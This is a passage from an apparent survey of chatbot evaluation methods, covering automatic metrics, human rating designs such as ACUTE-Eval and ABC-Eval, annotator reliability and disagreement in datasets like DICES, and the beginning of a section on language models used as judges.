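*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested such metrics on open-ended questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Five small open-weight language models, with 7 to 10 billion parameters, each answered 11,528 questions in under 50 words. The researchers compared each answer with every direct human reply to the question, typically 14. They then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped between questions, to see how high an irrelevant answer would score.

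Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings averaged about 29 per cent for real answers and 5 per cent for swapped ones, a difference of roughly two standard deviations. But the five models' averages all lay between 28.6 and 29.2 per cent, less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

BERTScore, which matches each word with the most similar word in the reference, showed the opposite pattern. Its raw scores of 85 to 87 per cent were only 1 to 3 points above the 84 per cent that swapped answers scored. One version, BERTScore precision, separated the models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but it ranked them almost exactly from the shortest answers (12 words on average) to the longest (33 words). After Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length, the largest difference was 0.09.

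Krishnappa and colleagues call this a trade-off between validity and the power to discriminate between systems, and attribute it to the metrics because every metric scored the same answers. However, the validity test was very easy, since a metric only had to distinguish a relevant answer from an answer to a different question, and RECOM has no human ratings of quality. The five models may also have been about equally good, in which case nearly equal scores were correct. They acknowledge both limitations, and note that three language models used as judges also separated the five only weakly.

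In a small comparison from DSTC10, seven annotators compared three chatbots' replies to offensive messages. They preferred BlenderBot 2.0 in 44 per cent of its comparisons, GPT-3 in 27 per cent and the organisers' baseline chatbot in 18 per cent. The chatbots' BERTScores were nearly identical, at 0.836, 0.831 and 0.832 respectively, with GPT-3 below the baseline.

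## Human rating methods compared with one another, from 2018

Researchers tested automatic metrics against human ratings but had no standard way of collecting those ratings. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* covers 20 papers, all from 2018 or later. In 16 of them, people judged a chatbot's reply to a conversation the chatbot had taken no part in. People talked to the chatbot themselves in only two. The papers used 21 names for the qualities people judged, and 11 of those names appeared in only one paper each. The same name could also mean different things. For example, one team used "consistency" for whether a reply was fluent and grammatical.

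Annotators usually gave a reply or a whole conversation a score from 1 to 5, often called a Likert rating. One annotator may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and people tend to judge later chatbots against the first one they saw. Researchers therefore tried other tasks and began to compare them.

### Continuous scales

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) gave four groups of 40 crowdworkers the same 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three chatbots. One group rated the replies from 1 to 6 for readability and coherence. A second group could use any number from 0 to 999, with a real person's reply fixed at 100 for comparison, as Novikova, Dušek and Rieser had done in 2018. For the third group, a formula set the value of the person's reply. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

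The intraclass correlation for readability, which measures how closely the scores matched, was 0.59 on the six-point scale and 0.95 when the real reply was fixed at 100. For coherence, it was 0.77 and 0.92. But scores for readability and coherence correlated with each other at 0.79 when the real reply was fixed at 100, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. Both groups read the same replies, so the difference must come from the task or the workers. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a given number. If everyone starts at 100 and takes off a similar amount for both qualities, their ratings will be more consistent but will differ less between readability and coherence.

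### Comparing whole conversations

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) asked annotators to choose between two chatbots instead of rating each one. An annotator sees two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A chatbot's score against another is the share of comparisons in which annotators choose it. Because annotators see whole conversations, they can notice when a chatbot repeats itself, which they could not do from a single reply. Researchers can also reuse old conversations to compare a new chatbot with earlier ones.

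Li and colleagues tested 13 question wordings. For each, about 20 annotators compared the same two conversations, one between people and one with a weak, repetitive chatbot. When asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6 per cent gave the most common answer. The figure was 86.7 per cent when they were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was interesting. With so few answers about a single pair of conversations, this gap could easily be due to chance. The percentages also cannot fall below 50, the flaw Carletta had found in such figures.

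In their later tests, Li and colleagues used the question wordings that had produced the highest agreement. They acknowledge that high agreement does not guarantee that people understand a question as intended. As a check, they had annotators compare conversations from the same chatbot, and the results were close to 50–50.

Conversations with people are expensive, so Li and colleagues also tried *self-chat*, where a chatbot talks to a copy of itself and annotators judge the conversation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the chatbot BlenderBot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation. BlenderBot's developers used self-chat to make some design choices and kept conversations with people for the final stage.

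### Guessing which speaker is a bot

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, had different chatbots talk to each other. Crowdworkers read the first few exchanges of these conversations, mixed in with conversations between people, and labelled each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure". A chatbot labelled "human" beats one labelled "unsure" or "bot", and "unsure" beats "bot".

Deriu and colleagues showed different workers the first two, three or five exchanges of a conversation (or one, two or three in a collection of shorter ones), which let them estimate how long each chatbot passed for a person. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare treatments. A "bot" label after five exchanges means that the worker detected the chatbot at some point during those five, while a "human" or "unsure" label means that it went undetected for at least five.

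An annotation took about 25 seconds, which makes the method cheap. To find out how many conversations it needs, Deriu and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of each size and checked how often the ranking stayed the same. For one collection of chatbots, 33 conversations per pair gave the same ranking at least 95 per cent of the time, while two others needed more than 40 to reach that level. But they had only 45 conversations per pair to draw from. A sample of 40 was almost the full set and would nearly always give the same ranking, so new conversations would have been a harder test.

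Deriu and colleagues' evidence on agreement is also weak. When one of two annotators labelled the worst chatbot "bot", the other did too 85 per cent of the time, which they compare with a chance level of 33 per cent. That level would be right if the three labels were equally common, but annotators labelled this chatbot "bot" most of the time, so the chance level was much higher.

The method's validity depends on what the chatbot is for. Seeming human was a reasonable goal for chatbots trained to imitate casual conversation. But a shop chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot would immediately fail to seem human, even if it created return labels quickly.

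### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested five crowdworker methods on the same chatbots. In two of them, a worker talked to one chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. In the third, the worker received two possible replies to every message, one from each of two chatbots, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. The last two methods used ACUTE-Eval, one with human-chatbot conversations and the other with self-chats.

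Smith and colleagues compared a large version of BlenderBot with three other versions. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length, the second had 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion, and the third was trained only on Reddit and not on dialogue collections. The table shows how often the main version won on the question of which chatbot workers preferred. For the two methods in which workers rated a single chatbot, the researchers calculated win rates by comparing randomly drawn ratings of each chatbot.

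| Main version against | Choice at every turn | Choice between conversations | Choice between self-chats | Yes or no for each reply | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Version trained only on Reddit | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No single method was best at separating all three pairs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Reddit version's replies often made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone who is mid-conversation and can see a sensible alternative. They think the slight differences between the large and small versions are easier to see over a whole conversation.

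They expected the main version to be better, so they counted a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better method. This is questionable for the first pair, which differed only in the minimum length of replies. Workers who see two texts side by side can easily tell which is longer, and may choose it for that reason. A customer who talks to one chatbot never sees the shorter alternative. The extra sensitivity of side-by-side choices could therefore be what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. The workers' explanations don't settle whether it is. Those who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed", and those who chose the shorter ones often used "simple" and "direct".

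The results for choices at every turn also depend partly on how they were analysed. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn and counted a chatbot as the winner of a conversation if it won more turns, because this separated the chatbots more clearly. The main version won 82 per cent of the remaining turns against the Reddit version, but 93 per cent of conversations. On the first turn, the main version won only 26 per cent of choices against the smaller version, perhaps because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

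Ratings from 1 to 5 given at the end of a conversation were the least repeatable for the same amount of work. Scores from the single-chatbot methods also varied with the day they were collected, so the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. The last few replies seemed to influence the final rating most, which suggests workers were partly rating what they remembered.

### Noisy ratings and stable averages

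Chatbots' average scores can stay nearly the same from one study to the next even when two people disagree about most conversations, because averaging k ratings divides the variance of the random error by k. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k annotators' ratings has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one annotator. If ρ is 0.30, five annotators have a reliability of 0.68 and twenty have 0.90, so the first four extra annotators add more than the next fifteen.

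*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) reported values similar to these. Crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, using a questionnaire designed for chatbots that make recommendations. The estimated reliability of satisfaction ratings was 0.30 with one annotator and 0.69 with about five. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, it was 0.12 with one and 0.41 with about five. By the formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require ten annotators for satisfaction and thirty for humanness.

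A simpler model of the same ratings gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in strictness between annotators. However, both models treat those differences as error, so they should give similar results, as they did for transparency (0.22 in both). The zeros may instead come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

Differences in group size can also be mistaken for differences in skill. Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that people who had never evaluated chatbots gave more reliable ratings than those who had. In the ranking task, the reliability coefficient for readability was 0.70 for 27 newcomers and 0.54 for 13 experienced workers. If these coefficients describe group averages, as seems likely because they fall in smaller groups, both correspond to a reliability of about 0.08 for one person, so experience made no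 difference in this task. On the six-point scale, newcomers' ratings are still more reliable after the same correction for group size.

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran the same study twice to test the stability of chatbots' average scores. Each crowdworker talked to six chatbots and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether the chatbot was fun or kept repeating itself. One chatbot was deliberately bad and replied with random sentences from other conversations, with some words swapped for unrelated ones. Ji and colleagues discarded all data from workers who did not rate this chatbot significantly lower than the others. This removed 31 per cent of workers in the first run and 44 per cent in the second.

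They then standardised the remaining scores by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. A generous worker's 80 and a strict worker's 50 can then count the same. The method assumes that workers saw equally good chatbots on average, since it would lower the scores of a worker who happened to get five good ones.

The overall scores of ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. Significance tests on pairs of chatbots led to the same conclusion in both runs 82 per cent of the time. Individual workers agreed less closely, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7, partly because they usually chose different topics to talk about.

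The correlation of 0.969 is easier to reach than it looks, because six of the chatbots were clearly better than the other four. A score that only sorted the ten into these two groups would correlate at 0.92 with the results of the first run. The averages also drew on many conversations: 1,075 in one run and 838 in the other, an average of about 96 per chatbot per run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the overall score from one conversation would need a reliability of only about 0.25 as a measure of the chatbot to produce averages this stable.

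The human ratings were so stable that noise in them cannot explain a metric's failure to match them. BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings at −0.88, so the chatbots that people liked best tended to have the lowest BLEU scores.

### Biases that annotators share

Averaging ratings across annotators does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and 20 per cent of the variance in one annotator's ratings comes from the quality of the replies, 10 per cent from a preference for long replies that every annotator shares, and 70 per cent from that annotator's own errors. The reliability of one annotator is then 0.30, because the shared preference counts towards the true score along with quality.

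With twenty annotators, the variance from their individual errors falls from 0.70 to 0.035. Reliability rises to 0.90, but the average score correlates with quality at only 0.77 (√(0.20/0.335)). With an unlimited number of annotators, reliability would reach 1, but the correlation would rise only to 0.82. Standardising each annotator's scores would not help either, because it removes differences between annotators, not the errors they share.

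Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings of each conversation and found that satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy were very strongly correlated. This is a halo effect, in which an annotator's general impression of a conversation influences every rating. With more annotators, the ratings would measure that impression more precisely but still would not separate trust from satisfaction.

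### ABC-Eval and its forty labels

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) is the fullest test of rating methods. It introduces a method called ABC-Eval and compares it with the usual ones. In ABC-Eval, annotators mark whether each reply shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier. The chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that show the behaviour.

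Finch and colleagues had students hold 100 conversations with each of four chatbots and judge the quality of the conversations. Paid annotators who had not taken part then gave each conversation 40 labels. Sixteen labels recorded behaviours. The other 24 came from judging eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and informativeness, in three ways: rating each reply, rating the whole conversation and choosing between two conversations. The researchers then ran four tests on the labels.

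A second annotator labelled 100 of the conversations. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most of the behaviours than for most of the ratings and choices. Training may explain some of this difference, because annotators had to practise each behaviour task on three conversations, with explanations of their mistakes, and pass a test before they could start.

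*Sensitivity.* Finch and colleagues collected 32 conversations for each of four chatbots and counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each label could tell apart at the 5 per cent level. Behaviour labels and ratings of each reply both distinguished about 3.3 pairs on average, ratings of whole conversations 2.3, and side-by-side choices only 0.8. Li and colleagues had claimed the opposite for side-by-side choices. Rating a whole conversation on all eight qualities took 2.8 minutes, while labelling the behaviours that Finch and colleagues recommended took 15.2. In the same time, an evaluator could therefore rate about five times as many whole conversations, which would narrow or close the gap in sensitivity.

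*Relation to overall quality.* The quality scores came from the students who had held the conversations, so the same person never supplied both the label and the score. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency predicted the scores well, and common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors. Labels to do with knowledge predicted the scores poorly, including the label for factual errors, even though it distinguished all six pairs of chatbots. Factual errors may still matter, because students could only mark a chatbot down for errors they noticed.

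To test whether a method's labels measured different things, Finch and colleagues predicted quality from all of them, then removed one at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. Seven behaviours were both strongly related to quality and distinct from one another: showing empathy, lacking it, contradicting oneself, repeating oneself, being irrelevant, ignoring the user and making common-sense errors. Ratings of individual replies were also fairly distinct. Ratings of whole conversations largely duplicated one another, so asking eight questions at the end of a conversation gives much less than eight questions' worth of information. Finch and colleagues still recommend one whole-conversation rating for overall quality, because it is cheap, along with behaviour labels to show what went wrong.

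A label can also fail to distinguish chatbots because of which ones are in the study. The label for insulting or hateful replies distinguished none of the six pairs, since these chatbots almost never produced any. It might work well on ruder chatbots. Finch and colleagues give a similar warning about the label for contradicting the user, because their four chatbots may have contradicted users equally often by coincidence.

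The chatbots were chosen in October 2021, and about 15 to 20 per cent of their replies contained common-sense errors. If current chatbots make far fewer of these errors, the common-sense label will vary too little to predict much, as happened with the label for insults. The ranking of the 40 labels therefore needs retesting on current chatbots, though the same four tests would still work.

### Ratings of newer chatbots

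*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) describes CRSArena-Eval, a collection of 467 conversations between people and nine chatbots that recommend films and other things. Its annotations first appeared with *FACE* (2025), an automatic evaluation method. Workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and Joko excluded those who agreed with experts on less than 30 per cent of hidden test questions. At least three people judged each item.

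Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.436 over seven qualities, compared with 0.327 for the same qualities in an earlier dataset, AB-ReDial. It ranged from 0.612 for the relevance of a reply to 0.226 for whether the chatbot tried to interest the user in something new. Joko attributes the higher average to better annotation. However, AB-ReDial consists of conversations between people, which may vary less in quality than conversations with nine different chatbots, and less variation lowers alpha even if the annotators are just as careful. The research behind the chatbots dates from 2019 to 2023, so they are not especially new.

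Studies of newer language models mostly use side-by-side choices, and agreement between annotators varies widely. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and chose the chatbot that the user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". They agreed on 47.4 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.19. Without the ties, agreement was 65.1 per cent and kappa 0.30. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three annotators gave preferences between the same pairs of replies, and kappa between any two of them ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Their kappa on a yes-or-no label was higher, at 0.38 to 0.51.

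Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters of conversations about dementia care had a kappa of 0.52 over 400 pairs. *HEART* (2026) compares emotional support from 16 language models and from people. It had 15 annotators for each comparison and reports a kappa of 0.67.

Agreement on a choice depends heavily on how different the two options are, so these figures do not show which team had the better annotators or instructions. A comparison of 16 models from five families with human writers probably includes many easy choices, and Li and colleagues had chosen an easy pair on purpose when they tested their questions. Two versions of one chatbot are usually hard to tell apart, so a developer comparing them may see agreement closer to 0.19 than to 0.67. At a kappa of 0.19, a verdict with a reliability of 0.80 would need about 18 annotators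 for each pair of conversations, if kappa is taken as a rough estimate of one annotator's reliability.

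## Disagreement between annotators as information

When researchers calculate how many annotators a reliable verdict needs, they treat every difference between annotators as error. This was long the standard view in language technology research, where researchers assumed that each item had one right label, that annotators who chose another were mistaken, and that a majority vote or an average would recover the truth.

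Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, listed the belief that disagreement is bad among seven "myths" of annotation. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed. The workers all agreed when a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. When a sentence described using DDT against the insects that spread typhus while antibiotics were scarce, some workers thought it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can show how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. They also found that more detailed instructions reduced disagreement without improving the labels. For example, one guideline told annotators to treat geographical relations as static, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from the city.

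Plank (2022, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*) proposed the term *human label variation* for plausible differences between annotators' labels. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank avoided "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. On this account, it makes sense to assume a single correct label when annotators judge whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when they judge whether a comment is toxic.

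Aroyo and Welty's examples show that some items have more than one defensible label. The examples don't support their further claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. A shop chatbot's answer about opening times can be wrong even if every annotator accepts it.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a customer gives up on returning a pair of shoes and types "Fine, I'll keep them." The chatbot replies "Great! Enjoy your new shoes!" One annotator marks the reply as offensive and another does not. One of them may have clicked without reading. The guideline may not cover unintended rudeness. The transcript may not show whether the customer was angry or content. Or the annotators may understand the guideline and the conversation the same way, but differ in how much cheerfulness they would tolerate from a company that had just failed them.

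An agreement coefficient can be equally low whether annotators disagree because of carelessness, an unclear guideline, too little context or different values. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and argue that problems with similar results often need different remedies. An evaluator can replace a careless annotator, rewrite an unclear guideline or show more of the conversation, but none of these will remove a difference in values.

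Having annotators rate the same replies again, after enough time to forget them, shows whether their disagreements are stable. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on 70 per cent of replies. If each also matches their own earlier ratings on only 72 per cent, most of the disagreement is inconsistency, caused by carelessness or by replies that could reasonably be rated either way. If each matches their own ratings on 95 per cent, the difference between them is stable, though it could come from different values or from consistently different readings of the same guideline.

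Evaluators usually check for carelessness by looking for very fast work or long runs of identical answers. Screening for disagreement with the majority is riskier because it also flags annotators who sincerely disagree. Aroyo and Welty rejected workers only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally didn't agree with any other individual worker. They left the least clear sentences out of this calculation so that workers wouldn't be penalized for receiving a batch of unclear ones.

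A pilot can expose an unclear guideline. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their instructions after about 50 trial items, then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1 per cent of items, which the researchers took as evidence that the guideline was no longer causing disagreement. This evidence is weak because a rule with two possible readings would usually split five people three to two rather than five ways.

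If an item itself is ambiguous, it should divide other annotators too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human annotators in 14 studies. The models agreed much less with people on texts that had divided the human annotators, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts. This suggests that the disagreement comes from the texts or the instructions rather than from particular annotators, but it does not show which of the two is the source.

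*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset in which five people labelled each chatbot turn. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On a yes-or-no task, an LLM judge scored 0.93 where all five agreed and about 0.76 where the most popular label had only a plurality. The researchers treat disagreement as a measure of difficulty. But where people are divided, the label counted as correct is also less certain, so some of the judge's apparent errors may not be errors.

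### Asking annotators for their reasons

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 cases in which annotators disagreed about which of two language model replies was better. It attributed the disagreements to causes including formatting, personal taste and refusals to answer. Annotators even disagreed about which of two refusals was better. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the annotators may have had other reasons.

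In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health, then interviewed the psychiatrists. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on ADHD. Some differences were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

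In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of the psychiatrists' ratings is a compromise that erases these distinct approaches, and that adding annotators would not resolve the disagreement.

The interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. But each of the three psychiatrists had a different philosophy, so the study cannot separate the effect of a school of thought from that of a personal habit, and a psychiatrist who was merely strict could find a principled reason for the rating afterwards. Jafari and colleagues also treat a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for one quality as a sign of structured disagreement. A difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha, because ratings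 of the same reply then differ more than ratings picked at random from the whole study.

Other clinicians have disagreed just as sharply about individual conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. In 27.5 per cent of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another "High Potential for Harm", so a middle score would misrepresent both. Clinicians also struggled to agree in calibration sessions for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that talk to adolescents. They concluded that the "ground truth" of clinical safety can be quite subjective.

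### Differences between groups in DICES

Researchers need many annotators for each conversation to find out whether people's backgrounds affect their judgements of chatbot safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from annotators in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans, whom the researchers had recruited to balance age and ethnic groups. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 annotators for low quality, leaving 104 annotators.

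Annotators answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, on matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the annotator's overall rating "unsafe", so even a low rate of careless errors could produce many wrong ratings. An annotator with a 2 per cent chance of ticking "yes" by mistake on each question would label 28 per cent of safe conversations unsafe.

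Just over 60 per cent of ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". The majority disagreed with an in-house expert's label on 34 per cent of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe". The experts wrote the guidelines for such work, so they may have applied them more strictly. The voting rule may also contribute, since a conversation that 45 per cent of people consider unsafe can still count as safe.

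*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares agreement within each demographic group with agreement between its members and everyone else. Age and gender had no significant effect on their own, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. White men agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.218) than with others (0.173). Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with others (0.134), though there were only nine of them. Only two of these alpha-based results for DICES remained significant after correction for multiple tests, one of which was the ratio of the two figures for White men. No group in these results had an alpha above 0.24, so people with the same background still disagreed a great deal.

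Groups can also differ in how often they call a conversation unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of the dataset with a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual annotators and conversations. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely than White annotators of either gender to find a problem.

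These results show that the choice of annotators can change a safety score, but not that each group has a shared view of safety. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose a large pool of annotators consists of two equal groups, and 60 per cent of the pool approves of each of two chatbot replies.

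| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A majority vote accepts both replies. The usual agreement figures do not distinguish them either, because two annotators picked at random agree about each reply 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). For reply B, however, two annotators from group 1 agree 82 per cent of the time, while two from different groups agree only 34 per cent of the time.

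The difference matters if the chatbot's users are not like the annotators. If 80 per cent of users belong to group 2, approval of reply A is still 60 per cent, but approval of reply B falls to 42 per cent. An ordinary panel of five annotators would probably miss the difference, because if the evaluator picks them at random, each reply has the same 68 per cent chance of majority approval.

Homan and colleagues give a real example from DICES that resembles reply B. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 annotators, 61 (59 per cent) rated this unsafe, including 70 per cent of the 23 Black annotators and 36 per cent of the 25 White annotators. With groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap this large by chance, and the researchers chose this one as an illustration. Even so, the history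 of lynching in the United States makes a real difference plausible.

### When one annotator accepts several answers

A single annotator may also find more than one answer defensible, because the conversation lacks context or the definition is vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most rating tasks conceal it by forcing annotators to choose one answer. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which includes every answer that could reasonably apply.

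Suppose 40 of 100 annotators label a reply "toxic" and 60 label it "not toxic". All 60 might consider "toxic" unreasonable, or 30 of them might find either label reasonable. The recorded labels are the same, but 40 annotators find "toxic" reasonable in the first case and 70 in the second. A company that blocks replies when at least half of annotators find "toxic" reasonable would block this one only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot infer from forced choices which labels annotators find reasonable unless the task specifies what to do when several labels fit, for instance by providing a "maybe" option for such cases.

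Forcing annotators to choose one answer can change which LLM judge looks best. Suppose annotators find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for some replies, but choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Judge A also gives both answers when asked for a response set, meaning every answer it finds reasonable, but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B gives only "not toxic" in either format. Judge B therefore matches the annotators' forced choices, while judge A matches their response sets.

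Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of selecting a language model as a judge on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and the fluency of summaries, using nine commercial models. They selected the judge that agreed best with people according to various statistics, then measured how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected on response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity on forced choices and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first on response sets.

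However, the people in these datasets had only made forced choices. The researchers had to simulate their response sets by varying one quantity:

β = P(response set includes the positive answer | annotator chose the negative answer)

In the example of the 60 annotators, β is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The researchers tried values in the range they had measured for language models, which was about 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. They assumed that β was the same for every item in a task. They also measured performance by comparison with the simulated response sets, which favours selecting judges by that same comparison. The experiments therefore show that forced choices can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

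### Alternatives to a single label

One option is to keep the *distribution* of labels, such as 60 per cent "acceptable" and 40 per cent "offensive", and test whether a metric predicts it. Plank lists cross-entropy among the possible scores:

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i, and qᵢ is the share the metric predicts. Lower scores are better. For this reply, a prediction of 60 and 40 per cent scores 0.67, while a prediction of 99 and 1 per cent scores 1.85. Both predictions have the right majority label, so both would have the same ordinary accuracy.

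Estimating a distribution of labels takes many annotators. If the true share for a label is 60 per cent, an estimate from five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the 104 annotators in DICES. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of labels in their medical task stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence, but warned that the number probably depends on the task.

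Asking annotators for a response set, meaning every label they find reasonable, works better when more than one label is defensible. This probably takes more thought than a forced choice, but an evaluator may not need response sets for every item. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, collecting both formats for 100 items and using them to correct the forced choices on the rest worked almost as well as collecting response sets for all of them.

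Neither method would distinguish replies A and B, which have the same overall distribution. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs results by group, with enough people in each, and may choose the wrong groups. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that individual annotators differ in how often they use each label and how far they agree with particular colleagues. An average for a demographic group would obscure these differences.

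### The case for reliable labels

If annotators have different ideas of what "unsafe" means, nobody can say what it means for a third of ratings to be "unsafe". Advocates of label variation can reply that the distribution of ratings may be reliable even if individual annotators disagree. If one DICES annotator has a reliability of roughly 0.17, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for the average of 104 annotators, but only about 0.51 for the average of five. Another 104 annotators recruited in the same way would therefore put the conversations in nearly the same order.

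A stable distribution of labels can still reflect a bad guideline. Aroyo and Welty report that medical experts marked one disease as the cause of another because they knew this to be true, although the sentence did not state it. Crowdworkers read the sentence more literally. The guideline could have specified whether to label what the sentence states or what is true in medicine, so this disagreement need not be treated as a difference in perspective.

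An evaluator can test for this by clarifying the guideline and collecting new labels. If the disagreement disappears and annotators think the new labels are right, the original guideline caused the disagreement. If they follow the rule but think the resulting labels are wrong, as someone might with the sentence about Lewinsky, the clarification has increased agreement but made the labels less valid.

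How to treat disagreement also depends on what is being measured. Whether a chatbot gave a shop's correct opening time has one answer, so an evaluator should check the shop's records rather than take a vote among annotators. Whether it contradicted itself usually has one answer too, and annotators can choose "cannot tell" in ambiguous cases. For offensiveness, people's reactions are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so reporting the distribution of ratings and the results by group is more suitable. Preferences about length or format vary with taste and purpose, so a single winner may suit few of the chatbot's users.

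Clinical safety involves both questions of fact, such as whether a reply gave a working crisis number, and questions on which psychiatrists differ, such as how directive the reply should be. An evaluator can score the two separately and report the experts' disagreement on the second. A company must still decide whether to send the reply, and may choose to block anything that one clinician in three considers dangerous. Choosing that threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a company that uses a majority vote sets it at 50 per cent by default.

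## Language models as judges of conversations, 2023 to 2026

A company needs dozens of ratings for every conversation to find out how many people, and which people, would consider a reply dangerous. Few evaluators can afford that, and since 2023 many have had a language model do the rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that many studies that rely on language models' labels never measure how well they match human ones.

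### From prompt to score

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with a conversation, a rubric that describes what to look for, and the required answer format. For the shop's chatbot, a rubric might define effectiveness as solving the customer's problem without a human employee, and describe conversations that deserve a 1, a 3 or a 5. The model writes a short assessment that ends in a number, which a program extracts.

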